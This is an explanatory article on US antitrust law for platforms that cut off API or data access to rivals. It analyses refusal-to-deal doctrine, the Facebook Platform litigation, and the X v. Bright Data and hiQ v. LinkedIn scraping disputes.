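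Requiring an earlier relationship helps judges, who can model an order on the old terms. But as Gorsuch acknowledged, it may also discourage a monopolist from cooperating with anyone, for fear that it can never stop. A platform that has never offered an API is therefore safer under this rule than one that opened its data and later withdrew access.

The profit-sacrifice test draws on the law on predatory pricing, under which a dominant firm may be liable for selling below cost to drive out competitors and raising its prices afterwards. Both reflect the concern that a large firm can survive losses for longer than a small one. But firms also give up short-term profit for good reasons, such as to promote a product or switch to a better one. Gorsuch therefore required proof that the sacrifice made sense only because it harmed competition.

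Novell had dealt with Microsoft before, but it could not show that Microsoft sacrificed short-term profit by withdrawing the APIs. The withdrawal might have made Windows slightly less attractive, yet Windows' market share rose from about 90% to at least 95%. Gorsuch added that any loss on Windows had to be set against the immediate gain on Office, because Microsoft was one company maximising its total profit. Novell had weakened its own case by arguing that Microsoft immediately won Office sales at its expense. Gates's email showed that he wanted to beat competitors, but by earning more money rather than less.

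Novell made two arguments to avoid the test, both of which would appeal to a developer who has lost API access. It argued that Microsoft had encouraged it to rely on the APIs and then raised its costs by withdrawing them. Gorsuch answered that almost any withdrawal of help fits that description, including Ski Co.'s. Novell also accused Microsoft of giving false technical reasons. That argument failed because Novell lost sales from the withdrawal itself, whatever reason Microsoft gave. So proving that Reddit's talk of costs was a pretext would probably not have helped Selig much.

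The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, asked the full Denver court to rehear the case. It objected that the judges had cleared Microsoft's conduct because the conduct was profitable overall, even if it had no other legitimate justification. The objection has force because a monopolist whose exclusion pays off immediately escapes liability, while one whose exclusion pays off later may not, though both could harm consumers equally. Gorsuch conceded that the test would miss some harmful refusals, but thought this better than having judges plan markets and push rivals into agreements. The appeals court in Chicago was less strict in 2020, when it revived a refusal claim against the cable company Comcast and held that a possible business justification did not defeat the claim at such an early stage.

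### A worked example

Suppose a dominant social network has offered a free API for years. Competing apps for reading posts send it visitors, and their developers pay it fees for optional services. Together, the visitors and fees are worth $4 million a year to the network. The network then closes the API. It loses the $4 million but keeps $10 million a year in advertising revenue that it would otherwise lose as people moved to the competing apps.

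The network dealt with the developers voluntarily and earned money from the API, which probably satisfies the requirement of earlier dealing. The network could still argue that the API was never profitable, since it earns $4 million but puts $10 million at risk.

Whether the network sacrificed profit depends on how a court treats the $10 million in advertising. If that money comes only from getting rid of competitors, the court should leave it out. Closing the API then loses the network $4 million a year and makes sense only because it excludes competitors.

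Under *Novell*, timing matters too. If the apps' users return at once and start seeing the network's advertisements, the network is $6 million better off in the first year and has sacrificed nothing. If instead the apps are still small and would not take any advertising for another three years, the network gives up $4 million a year in the meantime to stop them growing. That looks much more like Ski Co. turning away paying skiers.

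In a variation on this example, AI developers will pay the network $6 million a year for the same posts, but only if they can no longer get them free. Closing the API still costs the network $4 million, but it now brings in $6 million from these new customers.

| Effect of closing the API, per year | No AI buyers | AI buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Lost traffic and fees | −$4 million | −$4 million |
| AI licences | $0 | +$6 million |
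| **Result without the protected advertising** | **−$4 million** | **+$2 million** |
| Protected advertising | +$10 million | +$10 million |
| **Result with it** | **+$6 million** | **+$12 million** |

The network now gains $2 million, not counting the advertising. It has an ordinary business reason for closing the API, so the claim fails whether the $10 million arrives this year or in three years. The developers lose what they lost before, and users have just as few apps to choose from.

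The developers' best reply would be that the network made two separate decisions and should have to defend each one. It could have banned AI training in the API's terms and kept serving the reading apps. The licences would then still have earned $6 million, and the network would have avoided the $4 million it lost by shutting out the reading apps. The network would answer that it cannot tell what developers do with posts after downloading them. A court would need evidence on whether such a ban could work, though a court that follows *Novell* might consider only the combined financial result of the two decisions.

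### Essential facilities

Some lower courts have used another route that does not involve profit sacrifice. An essential facility is an input that a monopolist controls, that rivals cannot duplicate and that they need in order to compete. The usual test comes from *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), in which the appeals court in Chicago considered AT&T's refusal to connect a new long-distance company to its local telephone networks. The plaintiff has to show that:

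1. a monopolist controls the essential facility;
2. a competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it;
3. the monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it; and
4. the monopolist could feasibly provide it.

Under this test, the $4 million and the $6 million in the invented case would be largely irrelevant. Feasibility would be easy to show because the network ran the API for years, although a request for private messages would raise harder problems than one for public posts. The main dispute would be over whether a competitor could duplicate the data. A competitor could not persuade millions of people to write ten years of posts again, but if it could lawfully and cheaply scrape the public ones, the API would probably not be essential to it. An app like Apollo, which needed more than copies of posts, would have a stronger claim.

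The Supreme Court has never adopted the essential facilities doctrine. Lawyers trace it to cases in which the Court ordered access, including the St. Louis railway decision of 1912 and *Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973), about an electric utility that refused to sell wholesale power to towns setting up their own systems. But the Court did not use the name in those decisions, and it has since avoided the question. The appeals court in *Aspen* relied partly on the doctrine, but the justices upheld the verdict on other grounds and did not rule on that reasoning, as Bouknight (1985) notes in *Aspen Skiing Co. v Aspen Highlands Skiing*.

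In *Trinko* the Supreme Court said it had never recognized the essential facilities doctrine, and declined either to accept or to reject it. It added that the doctrine serves no purpose where rivals already have access, as Verizon's did under the telecommunications statute. Spulber and Yoo (2007), in *Mandating Access to Telecom and the Internet*, thought it unclear whether later courts would read the opinion as ending all antitrust claims for access. Hovenkamp considers the differences between this doctrine and the ordinary refusal standard obscure and mostly unimportant in practice. A plaintiff can still plead an essential facility, but relying on that claim alone would be unwise.

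### Conditions on customers

Plaintiffs do better when a monopolist offers to deal but attaches a condition. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lorain Journal Co. v. United States* (1951). The *Journal* was the dominant newspaper in Lorain, Ohio, and reached 99% of the town's families. When a new radio station began selling advertising, the newspaper stopped accepting local advertisements from merchants who also advertised on the radio. Many merchants needed to advertise in the newspaper, so they did not advertise on the radio.

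The publisher argued that a private business may choose its customers. The Court held that this right is not absolute and that the publisher could not use it to monopolise. The government did not have to show that the radio station was failing, because Section 2 also forbids attempts to monopolise.

The newspaper was free to turn an advertiser away altogether, but not to accept one on the condition that it stay off the radio station, because that condition also affects the station. A merchant whom the newspaper simply rejects can take its whole budget to the station, but a merchant who must choose between them will usually keep the one it cannot do without. The newspaper can therefore use its power over merchants to deprive the station of customers who wanted to buy from it.

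The reasons for protecting refusals are also weaker for conditions. *Brief for Amicus Curiae Federal Trade Commission in Support of Neither Party* (2024) points out that a court can strike down a condition without forcing competitors to negotiate or setting a price between them. The monopolist keeps its property, goes on selling to its own customers, and only has to stop telling them whom else they may deal with.

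Courts therefore judge a condition by its practical effects rather than by whether the monopolist sacrificed profit. They ask how much of the market it closes to competitors, how long it lasts and whether competitors can reach buyers some other way. The FTC's examples of monopolists that lost under this approach include a maker of false teeth that forbade its dealers to carry competing brands and a supplier of pipe fittings that cut off customers who bought from its only rival. In 2023 the Denver court that had decided *Novell* declined to apply the refusal-to-deal standard to an insulation company that allegedly threatened customers who bought from a newcomer.

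A condition can also be lawful. Exclusive contracts may secure a steady supply or give a distributor a reason to promote a product. In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld a twenty-year exclusive contract for coal because it affected less than 1% of the market. A small forum that demands exclusivity from its developers faces little antitrust risk. The same demand from a dominant network might deny a competitor most of the developers it needs.

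If the invented network denies a developer access to posts, the developer has to satisfy *Aspen*. If it supplies the posts only to developers who agree not to connect their apps to a competing network, a court can apply *Lorain Journal*, regardless of whether the network loses $4 million or makes $6 million. A promise that the developer will not itself compete with the network is harder to classify, because it may be only a refusal to supply competitors. The rulings on Facebook's API policies depended partly on that difference.

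### Listings that brokers contribute

In a current dispute over property listings, this distinction applies to data that outsiders supply. CoStar runs LoopNet, a site where brokers advertise commercial property. Its smaller competitor CREXi alleges that CoStar's contracts and threats stop brokers from giving their own listings and photographs to other sites. CREXi also alleges that CoStar's tool for displaying brokers' listings on their own websites contains technical blocks that keep competitors out.

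The trial court dismissed these claims and treated CoStar's conduct as a legitimate refusal to help a competitor. The FTC argued that the judge had used the wrong doctrine. CREXi had expressly disclaimed any right to CoStar's own data and wanted brokers to be free to share their own data.

The Ninth Circuit reinstated the claims in June 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear CoStar's appeal in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoStar Must Face CREXi's Revived Monopoly Claim as Justices Pass* (2026). CREXi still has to prove its allegations. The main argument for CoStar is that CREXi has relabelled a refusal to deal, since a company may set the terms on which others use its own software. That argument is reasonable for the display tool, but it does not explain why a broker should be unable to send the same photograph to two websites. CREXi's theory helps against a platform only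 if the platform restricts what its users or developers do with rivals, and large social networks generally let users post the same thing elsewhere.

### Several practices at once

A platform may raise its fees, cut off some developers and impose conditions on others within a few months. Defendants prefer courts to judge each practice separately. They cite *linkLine*, where the Supreme Court reasoned that "two wrong claims do not make one that is right" and refused to combine a failed complaint about wholesale terms with a failed complaint about retail prices.

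In 2024 the appeals court for Virginia, the Carolinas and two neighbouring states took a broader view, ruling in a case against Duke Energy that judges must consider a company's alleged anticompetitive acts "in their totality". NTE, a competing power company that needed Duke's transmission lines, alleged that Duke had offered a large customer an unfairly low price, cancelled an agreement to connect NTE's planned power plant and brought a baseless lawsuit. The trial judge had found each act lawful on its own, and the appeals court sent the case back.

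Ostoyich, Morello and Pankey (2026), who are defence lawyers, argue in *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions* that this contradicts *linkLine* and lets plaintiffs assemble a claim from lawful parts. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in January 2026. They call this a tacit endorsement, which overstates it, because a denial of review sets no precedent. Duke was still under pressure to settle. It reportedly faced more than half a billion dollars in tripled damages, and it settled on March 6, the day before the jury trial was due to begin.

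## How did the courts judge Facebook's API rules?

Facebook's rules for outside developers have been tested more fully under American antitrust law than any other API restriction. The FTC and 46 states challenged the rules as refusals to deal and as unlawful conditions. Two federal courts rejected the challenge, partly because they considered most of the conduct lawful and partly because the plaintiffs had sued too late.

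### An open platform

In 2007 Facebook launched Facebook Platform, a set of tools for connecting other companies' software to its network. Developers first used it to build "canvas" apps, such as games and personality quizzes, which ran inside the Facebook site. In 2010 Facebook added APIs for freestanding apps and outside websites.

One of these APIs, Find Friends, became central to the dispute. In *NY v. Facebook* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave the example of someone who had just installed an independent chess app and could search it for Facebook friends who already played, and invite others to join. Find Friends helped new social apps overcome the network effects that favour established ones. Users had built these lists of friends themselves, but could take them to another app this way only while Facebook kept the API open.

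Other APIs let people log in to outside sites with their Facebook accounts or press a "Like" button beside a news article. By May 2013, more than 10 million apps and websites had connected to Facebook. Developers paid nothing for access, but Facebook took a share of some apps' sales and gained visitors and data. In its case, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2021) decided alongside the states', the FTC alleged that by July 2012 people were sharing nearly a billion items a day to Facebook through these connections.

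### Three rules and seven apps

Facebook at first welcomed apps that competed with it. Between 2011 and 2013 it introduced three restrictions.

| Rule | Software covered | What it forbade |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | Canvas apps | Linking to, promoting or integrating with apps on competing social platforms |
| 2012 | Freestanding apps | Sending Facebook users' data to a competing social network without permission |
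| 2013 | Freestanding apps | Using Platform to promote a product that duplicated one of Facebook's core products, or to send user data to it, without permission |

Facebook paired the 2013 rule with a reciprocity requirement. An app that used the APIs to build social features had to make it easy for its users to share their activity back to Facebook. Data could therefore move into Facebook more freely than out to a competitor.

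The states named seven apps that Facebook cut off or blocked between 2013 and 2015: Voxer, Vine, MessageMe, Path, Circle, Tsū and Phhhoto. Path was a social network that limited how many friends a person could have. Vine was Twitter's short-video app, and Facebook blocked it within hours of its launch in early 2013. According to the FTC, Circle, a local social network, was gaining 600,000 to 800,000 users a day before Facebook revoked its access in December 2013, and almost none afterward. The FTC also alleged that Facebook acted against several messaging apps at once in August 2013.

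Facebook dropped the 2013 rule in December 2018. The 2011 rule had already disappeared from its policies, apparently as early as 2013. The FTC and the states sued on December 9, 2020.

### The theory of harm

Both complaints accused Facebook of unlawfully maintaining a monopoly in personal social networking through its API rules and its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which the states together called a "buy-or-bury" strategy. In its amended complaint, the FTC described the API rules as a bargain in which developers got access only if they agreed not to compete with Facebook's core services or help potential rivals grow.

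The plaintiffs argued that closing the APIs kept rivals small. An app that lost Find Friends could no longer show new users which of their friends already used it, so fewer new users had a reason to stay. Some of the app's other features also stopped working properly. The states alleged that developers and investors saw what had happened to these apps and avoided the social networking business.

The states also argued that the 2011 rule raised users' switching costs by discouraging developers from making apps that worked across two networks. Such an app could have spared people some of the work of rebuilding a list of friends. The states claimed that people had fewer and worse privacy options as a result. They treated this as a higher price, because people give Facebook their attention and data instead of money.

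Facebook (2021) replied that its rules only stopped competitors from making unrestricted use of a platform it owned. It also argued that both of the FTC's theories failed because it had no monopoly in a market for developers.

### A lawful policy and possibly unlawful revocations

Judge James Boasberg ruled on both cases on June 28, 2021. Facebook had asked him to dismiss them, so he assumed the alleged facts were true and asked whether they could justify the orders the plaintiffs wanted. He dismissed the FTC's complaint because the agency had not adequately alleged Facebook's share of the market, but he allowed the agency to amend it. His analysis of the API rules in that case was therefore guidance for the parties. In the states' case, he dismissed the API claims on the basis of the same analysis.

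Boasberg held that a general policy of denying competitors access to APIs is lawful. Under the test he applied, a refusal is unlawful only if the monopolist previously dealt with the competitor voluntarily, sacrifices short-term profit by refusing, and still supplies the same product to other, similar customers. The first two requirements come from *Novell*, and he drew the third from *Aspen* and later cases.

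Announcing a policy does not meet these requirements. The plaintiffs objected that the policy deterred developers from adding features that might compete with Facebook. Boasberg answered that Facebook "had no antitrust duty to avoid creating that deterrent". The plaintiffs also could not combine several refusals into an unlawful scheme unless each refusal met the *Aspen* test by itself.

The claim about Vine failed because it required earlier dealing, and Facebook had never given Vine access. This requirement is hard on new companies, which have no history with the platform when they launch. Facebook would have been at greater legal risk if it had let Vine use Find Friends for a year and then cut it off.

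Path, Circle and several others had API access before Facebook revoked it. Boasberg accepted that those revocations might have violated Section 2, but he did not decide whether they had, because he thought it was too late for an injunction.

### Too late for an injunction

The states had sued under Section 16 of the Clayton Act, which allows injunctions against threatened harm from antitrust violations. To get an injunction preventing a future violation, they had to show that one was likely. They could not, because the last revocation they cited, of Tsū's access, was in September 2015, and Facebook had dropped its API rules in 2018.

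Another kind of court order repairs the continuing effects of a past violation. The states had alleged such effects, including weaker competitors and discouraged investors, but Boasberg saw no order that would reverse them. He could not retroactively restore the access the apps had lost in 2013, and some of the companies no longer existed. Damages are the usual remedy for a past wrong, but the states had not asked for any, and the four-year deadline for seeking them had probably passed.

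The FTC sued under a different statute, Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency seek a court injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. All of the FTC's examples dated from 2013, but it predicted that Facebook would bring back the rules once public scrutiny passed. Boasberg replied that the scrutiny showed no sign of passing, and that merely restoring a lawful policy would not be a violation.

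The FTC could not challenge the old revocations under Section 13(b), but it might still have been able to do so in its own administrative proceedings. Boasberg pointed out that these cover companies that have violated the law in the past, and that the Justice Department can also seek antitrust injunctions.

### Conditions on developers

The plaintiffs' other theory, conditional dealing, did not require them to show that Facebook had sacrificed profit. They compared Facebook to the newspaper in *Lorain Journal*, which turned away merchants who also advertised on the radio.

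The plaintiffs argued that a monopolist breaks the law when it supplies others on condition that they do not compete with it. Boasberg thought this version of the theory was too broad, because any refusal to supply competitors can be described that way, and the general freedom to refuse would disappear. He read *Lorain Journal* as covering a monopolist that interferes in dealings between its rivals and third parties. If Facebook had given developers access only on condition that they not work with other social networks, he wrote, it could plausibly have violated Section 2.

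Boasberg did not think the 2011 rule went that far. It controlled what an app could do inside Facebook. The developer of a personality quiz could build the same quiz for Google+, Google's social network at the time, as long as the Facebook version did not send people there. He compared the rule to a newspaper's policy of accepting advertisements from the radio station's customers but not letting those advertisements mention the station.

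The 2012 and 2013 rules covered freestanding apps, but Boasberg found that they left developers largely free to work with Facebook's rivals. *The Washington Post*'s app, for example, could still offer a Google login or a button for sharing articles on Path. The FTC's best argument rested on the 2013 ban on using Platform to "promote" a competing product. Read broadly, the ban could have stopped an independent app from steering its users to Path. Boasberg called that reading implausible, especially because the FTC had given no example of Facebook punishing a developer for working with a rival.

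### The FTC's second attempt

The FTC filed an amended complaint in August 2021 with more detail about Facebook's market share. In January 2022 Boasberg let the agency proceed with its challenge to the Instagram and WhatsApp purchases. He did not let it proceed with its claims about the API rules, because Facebook had abandoned the rules in 2018 and the last alleged enforcement was even earlier. He also refused to let the FTC gather evidence to support those claims.

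Boasberg treated the purchases differently from the revocations because he reasoned that holding an acquired company can be a continuing violation, while a revocation is over once it happens, even if its effects last. Facebook had bought Instagram in 2012, before it cut off any of the seven apps, but it still owned Instagram. The case therefore went to trial without the API claims. In November 2025, Boasberg ruled for the company, by then called Meta, because the FTC had not proved that Meta currently held a monopoly.

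### The states' appeal

The states appealed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled against them on April 27, 2023, in *State of New York v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* The court agreed with Boasberg and in places added reasons of its own. Judge A. Raymond Randolph, who wrote the opinion, called the lawsuit "not only odd, but old".

The court rejected the claims about Instagram and WhatsApp because of laches, a doctrine that bars a request for an injunction when the plaintiff waited unreasonably long and the delay harmed the defendant. Facebook wanted the court to reject the API claims on the same ground, but the judges declined to consider that argument because Facebook had not raised laches against those claims in its original motion.

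The judges began with the text of the 2011 rule. The states had said it targeted any app that linked to competing networks, but the FTC's complaint, filed the same day as theirs, quoted the rule, which covered only "Apps on Facebook". The judges checked the quotation against an archived copy of Facebook's website and news reports from 2011. They concluded that the rule left developers "entirely free" to build apps for Facebook's competitors and was nothing like the newspaper's policy in *Lorain Journal*.

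The claim would have failed even on the states' reading of the rule, because the states had not adequately alleged that it closed a substantial part of the market to competitors. They had not explained how much other networks needed cross-network apps, what share of developers the rule discouraged, or whether cross-network apps were the most efficient way for a rival to gain users.

COSAL, a group that supports antitrust enforcement, had complained that Boasberg in effect required total foreclosure. The appeals court required only substantial foreclosure, but still expected detail that plaintiffs may struggle to get before they see the defendant's records. The states, however, had cooperated with the FTC in investigating Facebook before they sued.

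The appeals court treated the 2013 rule as a refusal to help competitors. Randolph wrote that condemning it would assume a dominant firm must lend its facilities to potential rivals, an assumption that is difficult to make after *Trinko*. He added that courts should be careful with new practices, since many that look anticompetitive turn out not to be, and that judges are badly placed to run companies. *Aspen* did not help the states where Facebook had no earlier dealings with an app. The states also complained that Facebook had made rivals' content work less well or reach fewer people. The court treated this as a refusal to deal too, because the Supreme Court had treated Verizon's late and incomplete service as one.

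The D.C. Circuit held that an injunction over the apps Facebook had admitted and then cut off would be pointless even if the states proved everything they alleged, because Facebook had ended the policy and the companies were defunct or had changed their businesses. The court did not decide whether cutting off the apps was lawful at the time. Judge Randolph also called the seven apps "a drop in the bucket" compared with the 10 million that had connected to Facebook.

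The comparison with 10 million apps and websites is unconvincing as a measure of harm. Most of them were never going to challenge Facebook, and the states' complaint was that Facebook singled out the few that might. The court's point about the remedy is stronger, because an order in 2023 could not have given Circle the users it might have gained in 2014.

### The government's opposing argument

The U.S. Department of Justice had sided with the states, arguing in *Brief of the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2022) that Boasberg had mistaken conditions on access for refusals. A refusal weakens the rival that loses access, but a condition also leads some other developers to avoid working with rivals or drop plans to become rivals. Because Facebook kept giving those developers access, the department saw a deal with restrictive terms rather than a refusal.

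It did not think the narrow scope of the 2011 rule should matter either. In its 2001 Microsoft decision, the D.C. Circuit had condemned restrictions on software developers that covered only programs for Windows.

Randolph answered that when Facebook banned a rival, the rival lost access and was weaker for it, which is exactly the effect the government said a refusal has. This fairly describes what happened to Path and Circle, but it does not cover a developer who kept access by leaving out a feature that Facebook might have disliked.

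Boasberg had said of that developer that Facebook had no duty to avoid deterring competition. The government replied by relying on a distinction in an article by the law professor Herbert Hovenkamp, which Boasberg had cited. Hovenkamp counts a refusal as simple when it depends on a status the other firm cannot readily change, such as being a competitor. The Justice Department argued that a developer can decide whether to become a competitor, and that Facebook's rules were meant to influence that decision. If that is right, though, most policies against supplying competitors would count as conditions rather than simple refusals, since almost any customer could decide to compete. The government's theory needs another limit, and requiring proof that developers changed their products might provide one.

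The department also objected to Boasberg's three requirements. The Supreme Court did not ask about earlier dealings when it decided *Otter Tail*, the case about an electric utility that would not supply towns. Other courts have treated the facts of *Aspen* as useful evidence rather than as requirements. The department thought it especially unfair to expect plaintiffs to rule out every business justification before they had seen any of the defendant's evidence.

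Its most distinctive argument was that Facebook's network differs from Verizon's. Users and developers created much of its value, and Facebook can often add another connection at almost no cost. Limiting what developers gain from their work may discourage them from investing, so the usual concern about incentives applies to them as well as to Facebook. Sharing was already the norm on Platform, and a judge could strike out the offending conditions without having to set a price. The D.C. Circuit did not discuss these differences. Its general concern about courts managing a company's affairs applies less easily to an API that Facebook had offered free on standard terms.

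The government also wanted the courts to consider the API rules together with the acquisitions. It argued that acts that each keep rivals small can reinforce one another where network effects are strong. The D.C. Circuit assessed the rules and the acquisitions separately. In the Duke Energy case in 2024, another appeals court assessed the challenged acts together.

Finally, the Justice Department argued that the judge had ruled out an injunction too early. An order does not have to reverse the original wrong. Microsoft, for example, had to disclose certain APIs to help new competitors, even though withholding those APIs had not been part of its violation. The D.C. Circuit saw no use in an order about the seven apps and did not consider whether a broader order might help other developers.

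### If a developer sues in time

A developer who loses API access today and sues promptly would avoid some, but not all, of the obstacles that defeated the states.

| Issue | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General policy against supplying competitors | Lawful | Substance |
| Refusing an app with no earlier access | Lawful | Substance |
| 2011 rule on links to rival networks | No valid claim | Substance |
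| 2012 and 2013 rules as conditions on developers | No valid claim, in the district court's view | Substance |
| Cutting off apps that already had access | Legality undecided | Delay and lack of a useful injunction |

Only the apps that Facebook cut off would benefit from an earlier lawsuit, and they would still have to show that Facebook gave up short-term profit, which neither court examined. Facebook presumably lost visits and data when it disconnected Circle, and it charged developers nothing for access, so it did not save money by refusing to sell at a loss. But seven apps out of 10 million may have contributed very little to its income.

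*Novell*'s approach to timing creates another problem. A plaintiff can more easily show a short-term sacrifice if the app was small when Facebook cut it off, but will then find it harder to prove that losing the app damaged competition. Circle was allegedly gaining at least 600,000 users a day, which would help a plaintiff prove the damage but make the sacrifice harder to show.

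## What have scrapers and developers won?

Private companies usually sue soon after losing access to data, so they avoid the delay that defeated the states in the Facebook case, but most have still won little. The main exception under antitrust law is an order of April 18, 2025, in which Judge William Alsup let Bright Data pursue counterclaims against X over X users' public posts. Bright Data never had to prove its allegations, because the two companies settled in principle two months later.

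### Bright Data's counterclaims

Bright Data scrapes public posts from X and sells them to companies that want to know, for example, what people say about their products. X sells the same posts through its API. X sued to stop the scraping, and in December 2024 Bright Data filed counterclaims under Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act and the laws of California, Nevada and Texas.

Bright Data traced X's conduct to Elon Musk's plans for AI. According to its counterclaim, quoted in CTech's *Bright Data countersues Musk’s X, accusing it of monopolizing public data access*, Musk founded xAI in July 2023 and wanted to train its models on X's posts. But X did not own the posts and could not stop others from using them. X first tried showing posts only to registered users, but gave this up after Meta launched Threads. It then changed its terms to let it supply posts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, and to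 forbid other companies from scraping them. Bright Data also alleged that X sharply raised the price of its data subscriptions.

Bright Data added that xAI had approached it in May 2024 for help with scraping other websites, some of which had terms like X's. Such hypocrisy would have made X's objections to scraping less persuasive to a jury, though it would not have shown that X was a monopolist.

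The counterclaims covered four American and global markets. Varona (2025), in *X Loses Bid To Toss Data Scraper's Antitrust Counterclaims*, names one as the American market for "public-square data". McCarthy found it creative to put X and Bright Data in the same market, and noted that arguments treating a private company as a public square rarely succeed. But the two companies sell copies of the same posts to similar buyers. It is harder to show that those buyers would not accept posts from Reddit or Threads instead.

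### A ban on buying from scrapers

Bright Data's strongest allegation was that X's terms also restrict its customers. The terms forbid users to scrape or sell posts, or to "facilitate" either, and a company that buys scraped posts arguably facilitates the scraping. Since X applies its terms to everyone who uses the site, Bright Data would struggle to find a customer who could buy from it without breaking a contract with X. Bright Data described the result as "de facto exclusive contracts covering nearly the entire market".

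X backed the ban with liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance for a breach of contract. The sum is $15,000 per million posts, and it also applies to anyone who helps others break the terms.

Suppose a retailer wants two million posts that mention its brands. At X's 2026 price of half a cent each, they would cost $10,000. A scraper offers to collect them in one day for $2,000. The retailer would save $8,000 but could owe X $30,000. The offer is worth taking only if the retailer thinks the chance of having to pay is below about 27%, and lawyers' fees would lower that threshold. A cautious company would probably buy from X even if it doubted that a court would enforce the $30,000 charge.

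Alsup accepted that X's terms could have this effect. According to MLex's *X Corp. must face US antitrust claims in data-scraping case, judge rules* (2025), he found that the terms bar X's data customers, and any other user, from ever buying from a business that scrapes public posts X does not own. He thought anyone "browse-wrapped by such an agreement", meaning that the website treats them as accepting it simply by using the site, might well avoid scrapers altogether.

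### More than a refusal to deal

If X had only blocked Bright Data's bots or declined to sell it API access, Bright Data would have had to satisfy the strict test for refusals to deal. But X's terms also restricted what its customers could buy from others. Like the newspaper in *Lorain Journal*, X was allegedly using customers' need for its service to keep them away from a competitor. Even if Bright Data got past X's technical barriers and collected the posts, it could still find no one willing to risk buying them.

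Facebook's 2011 rule was narrower than X's terms. It still let developers build whatever they liked for competing networks, while X's terms, as Alsup read them, barred customers from buying from scrapers at all.

X replied that it did not have to let rivals "free-ride" on its work in building the platform (Yuan, 2025, *X asks US court to throw out antitrust counterclaims*). A scraper that pays for neither the site nor its servers can undercut the company that does, leaving it less reason to invest. X had alleged in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that scrapers made up only 3% to 5% of its total traffic but crowded onto particular servers, so that it had to spend more than $100 million a year on extra capacity. Bright Data denied costing X anything.

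Free-riding is a good reason to let X block scrapers or recover the cost of serving them, but a weaker reason to penalise the scrapers' customers. X could argue that it has no other practical way to deter companies that disguise their bots, and that the law punishes buyers of stolen goods for the same reason. That comparison assumes that X has the right to protect the posts, but Alsup had already held in 2024 that X could not use its contracts to control the copying of posts whose copyright belongs to its users.

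### An early appeal and a settlement

Alsup denied most of X's motion to dismiss, but he assumed Bright Data's allegations were true and did not find that X had done anything unlawful. Bright Data would still have had to prove that its alleged markets existed, that X had monopoly power in them, and that X's terms had kept customers away.

American litigants normally must wait for a final judgment to appeal, but X asked to appeal the order immediately. MLex's *X Corp. reply supports quick appeal on US antitrust claims* (2025) quotes X as warning that many other websites ban scraping and could face "crippling antitrust exposure". Bright Data called the order narrow and said X was raising ordinary questions of fact, according to MLex's *Bright Data opposes X Corp. bid for quick appeal* (2025).

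X's warning seems exaggerated, because most websites have no monopoly power, and a ban on scraping need not include a ban on buying from scrapers. Large platforms have more reason to worry, because they cannot be sure whether they have monopoly power until a court defines the market, which may take years.

MLex reported on June 21, 2025, that X and Bright Data had reached a settlement in principle (*X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping*, 2025). The court then paused the case while they worked on the final terms (Eslinger, *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper*, 2025). No appeals court ruled on Bright Data's theory. Other judges may find Alsup's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. X has kept the charge in its terms.

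Future plaintiffs may get more help from the Ninth Circuit's decision in CREXi's case against CoStar, which came in the same month as the settlement. District courts in California must follow that decision, which also concerned a company accused of using contracts to keep others from dealing with its competitors.

### hiQ's antitrust claims

hiQ had tried an antitrust case against LinkedIn in the same district some years earlier, with much less success. It alleged that LinkedIn developed its own version of hiQ's predictions about employees and then, in 2017, blocked hiQ and other companies in this business, known as people analytics. Google and Bing could still copy the same profiles.

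Judge Edward Chen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed these claims in September 2020, in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. He first found that hiQ had defined the people analytics market too vaguely. An employer could analyse its own performance reviews or survey its staff, and useful information about workers might also be available from Google, Facebook and industry directories. hiQ had not explained why analytics based on those sources would not be a substitute for its own. Bright Data avoided part of this problem by claiming a market in the posts themselves.

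The refusal-to-deal theory also failed. LinkedIn employees had attended hiQ's conferences, where hiQ spoke openly about collecting LinkedIn data, and one had accepted an award there. Chen held that LinkedIn's knowledge and tolerance of the scraping did not amount to a course of dealing, because the two companies had done no business with each other. He cited a 2008 Ninth Circuit decision that rejected a similar claim against MySpace, then a leading social network.

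hiQ also could not show that LinkedIn had sacrificed short-term profit. It argued that its products made LinkedIn more valuable by showing employers what they could learn from the profiles. But it had not alleged that any employer stopped using LinkedIn after the block, and Chen considered the supposed loss speculative.

A year before the ruling, Drivas's *Liability for Data Scraping Prohibitions under the Refusal to Deal Doctrine* had proposed an approach more generous to scrapers. It would count supplying data freely to the public as a voluntary course of dealing, and would have courts weigh a scraping ban's benefits to competition against its harms. This would remove the obstacle hiQ met, since LinkedIn had shown the profiles to everyone for years. It would also give websites a reason to put their pages behind a login from the start, before a duty to deal could arise.

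hiQ's other theories did no better. Chen would not decide whether LinkedIn was an essential facility until hiQ had defined the market that supposedly depended on it. hiQ also alleged that LinkedIn had attracted members by promising that their information would remain their own and could be shared publicly, and then used their dependence on the network against its competitors. Chen answered that the law on locked-in customers protects those customers from exploitation. hiQ was complaining about harm to analytics companies.

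hiQ did win one point that may help other scrapers. Antitrust law generally does not punish a company for asking a court or another part of government for help, and this protection extends to letters threatening a lawsuit. LinkedIn argued that it therefore could not owe damages over its letters to hiQ. Chen disagreed because the letters reinforced LinkedIn's technical block, which was not a request to any court. He also refused to limit damages to the six days in June 2017 when the block was in place, since it could have put off customers long afterwards.

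Chen let hiQ rewrite its market definition, but its antitrust claims never reached trial.

### What California law adds

hiQ had done better in 2017 with a claim under Section 17200 of California's business code, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice can be unfair without breaking antitrust law. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the state's Supreme Court held that a company may sue a competitor for conduct that threatens to become an antitrust violation, or that "violates the policy or spirit" of antitrust law because it has comparable effects. Farella Braun + Martel's *How Antitrust and Unfair Competition Laws Affect Platform Providers’ Relationships With ISVs* reports that companies facing the loss of platform access frequently bring this claim.

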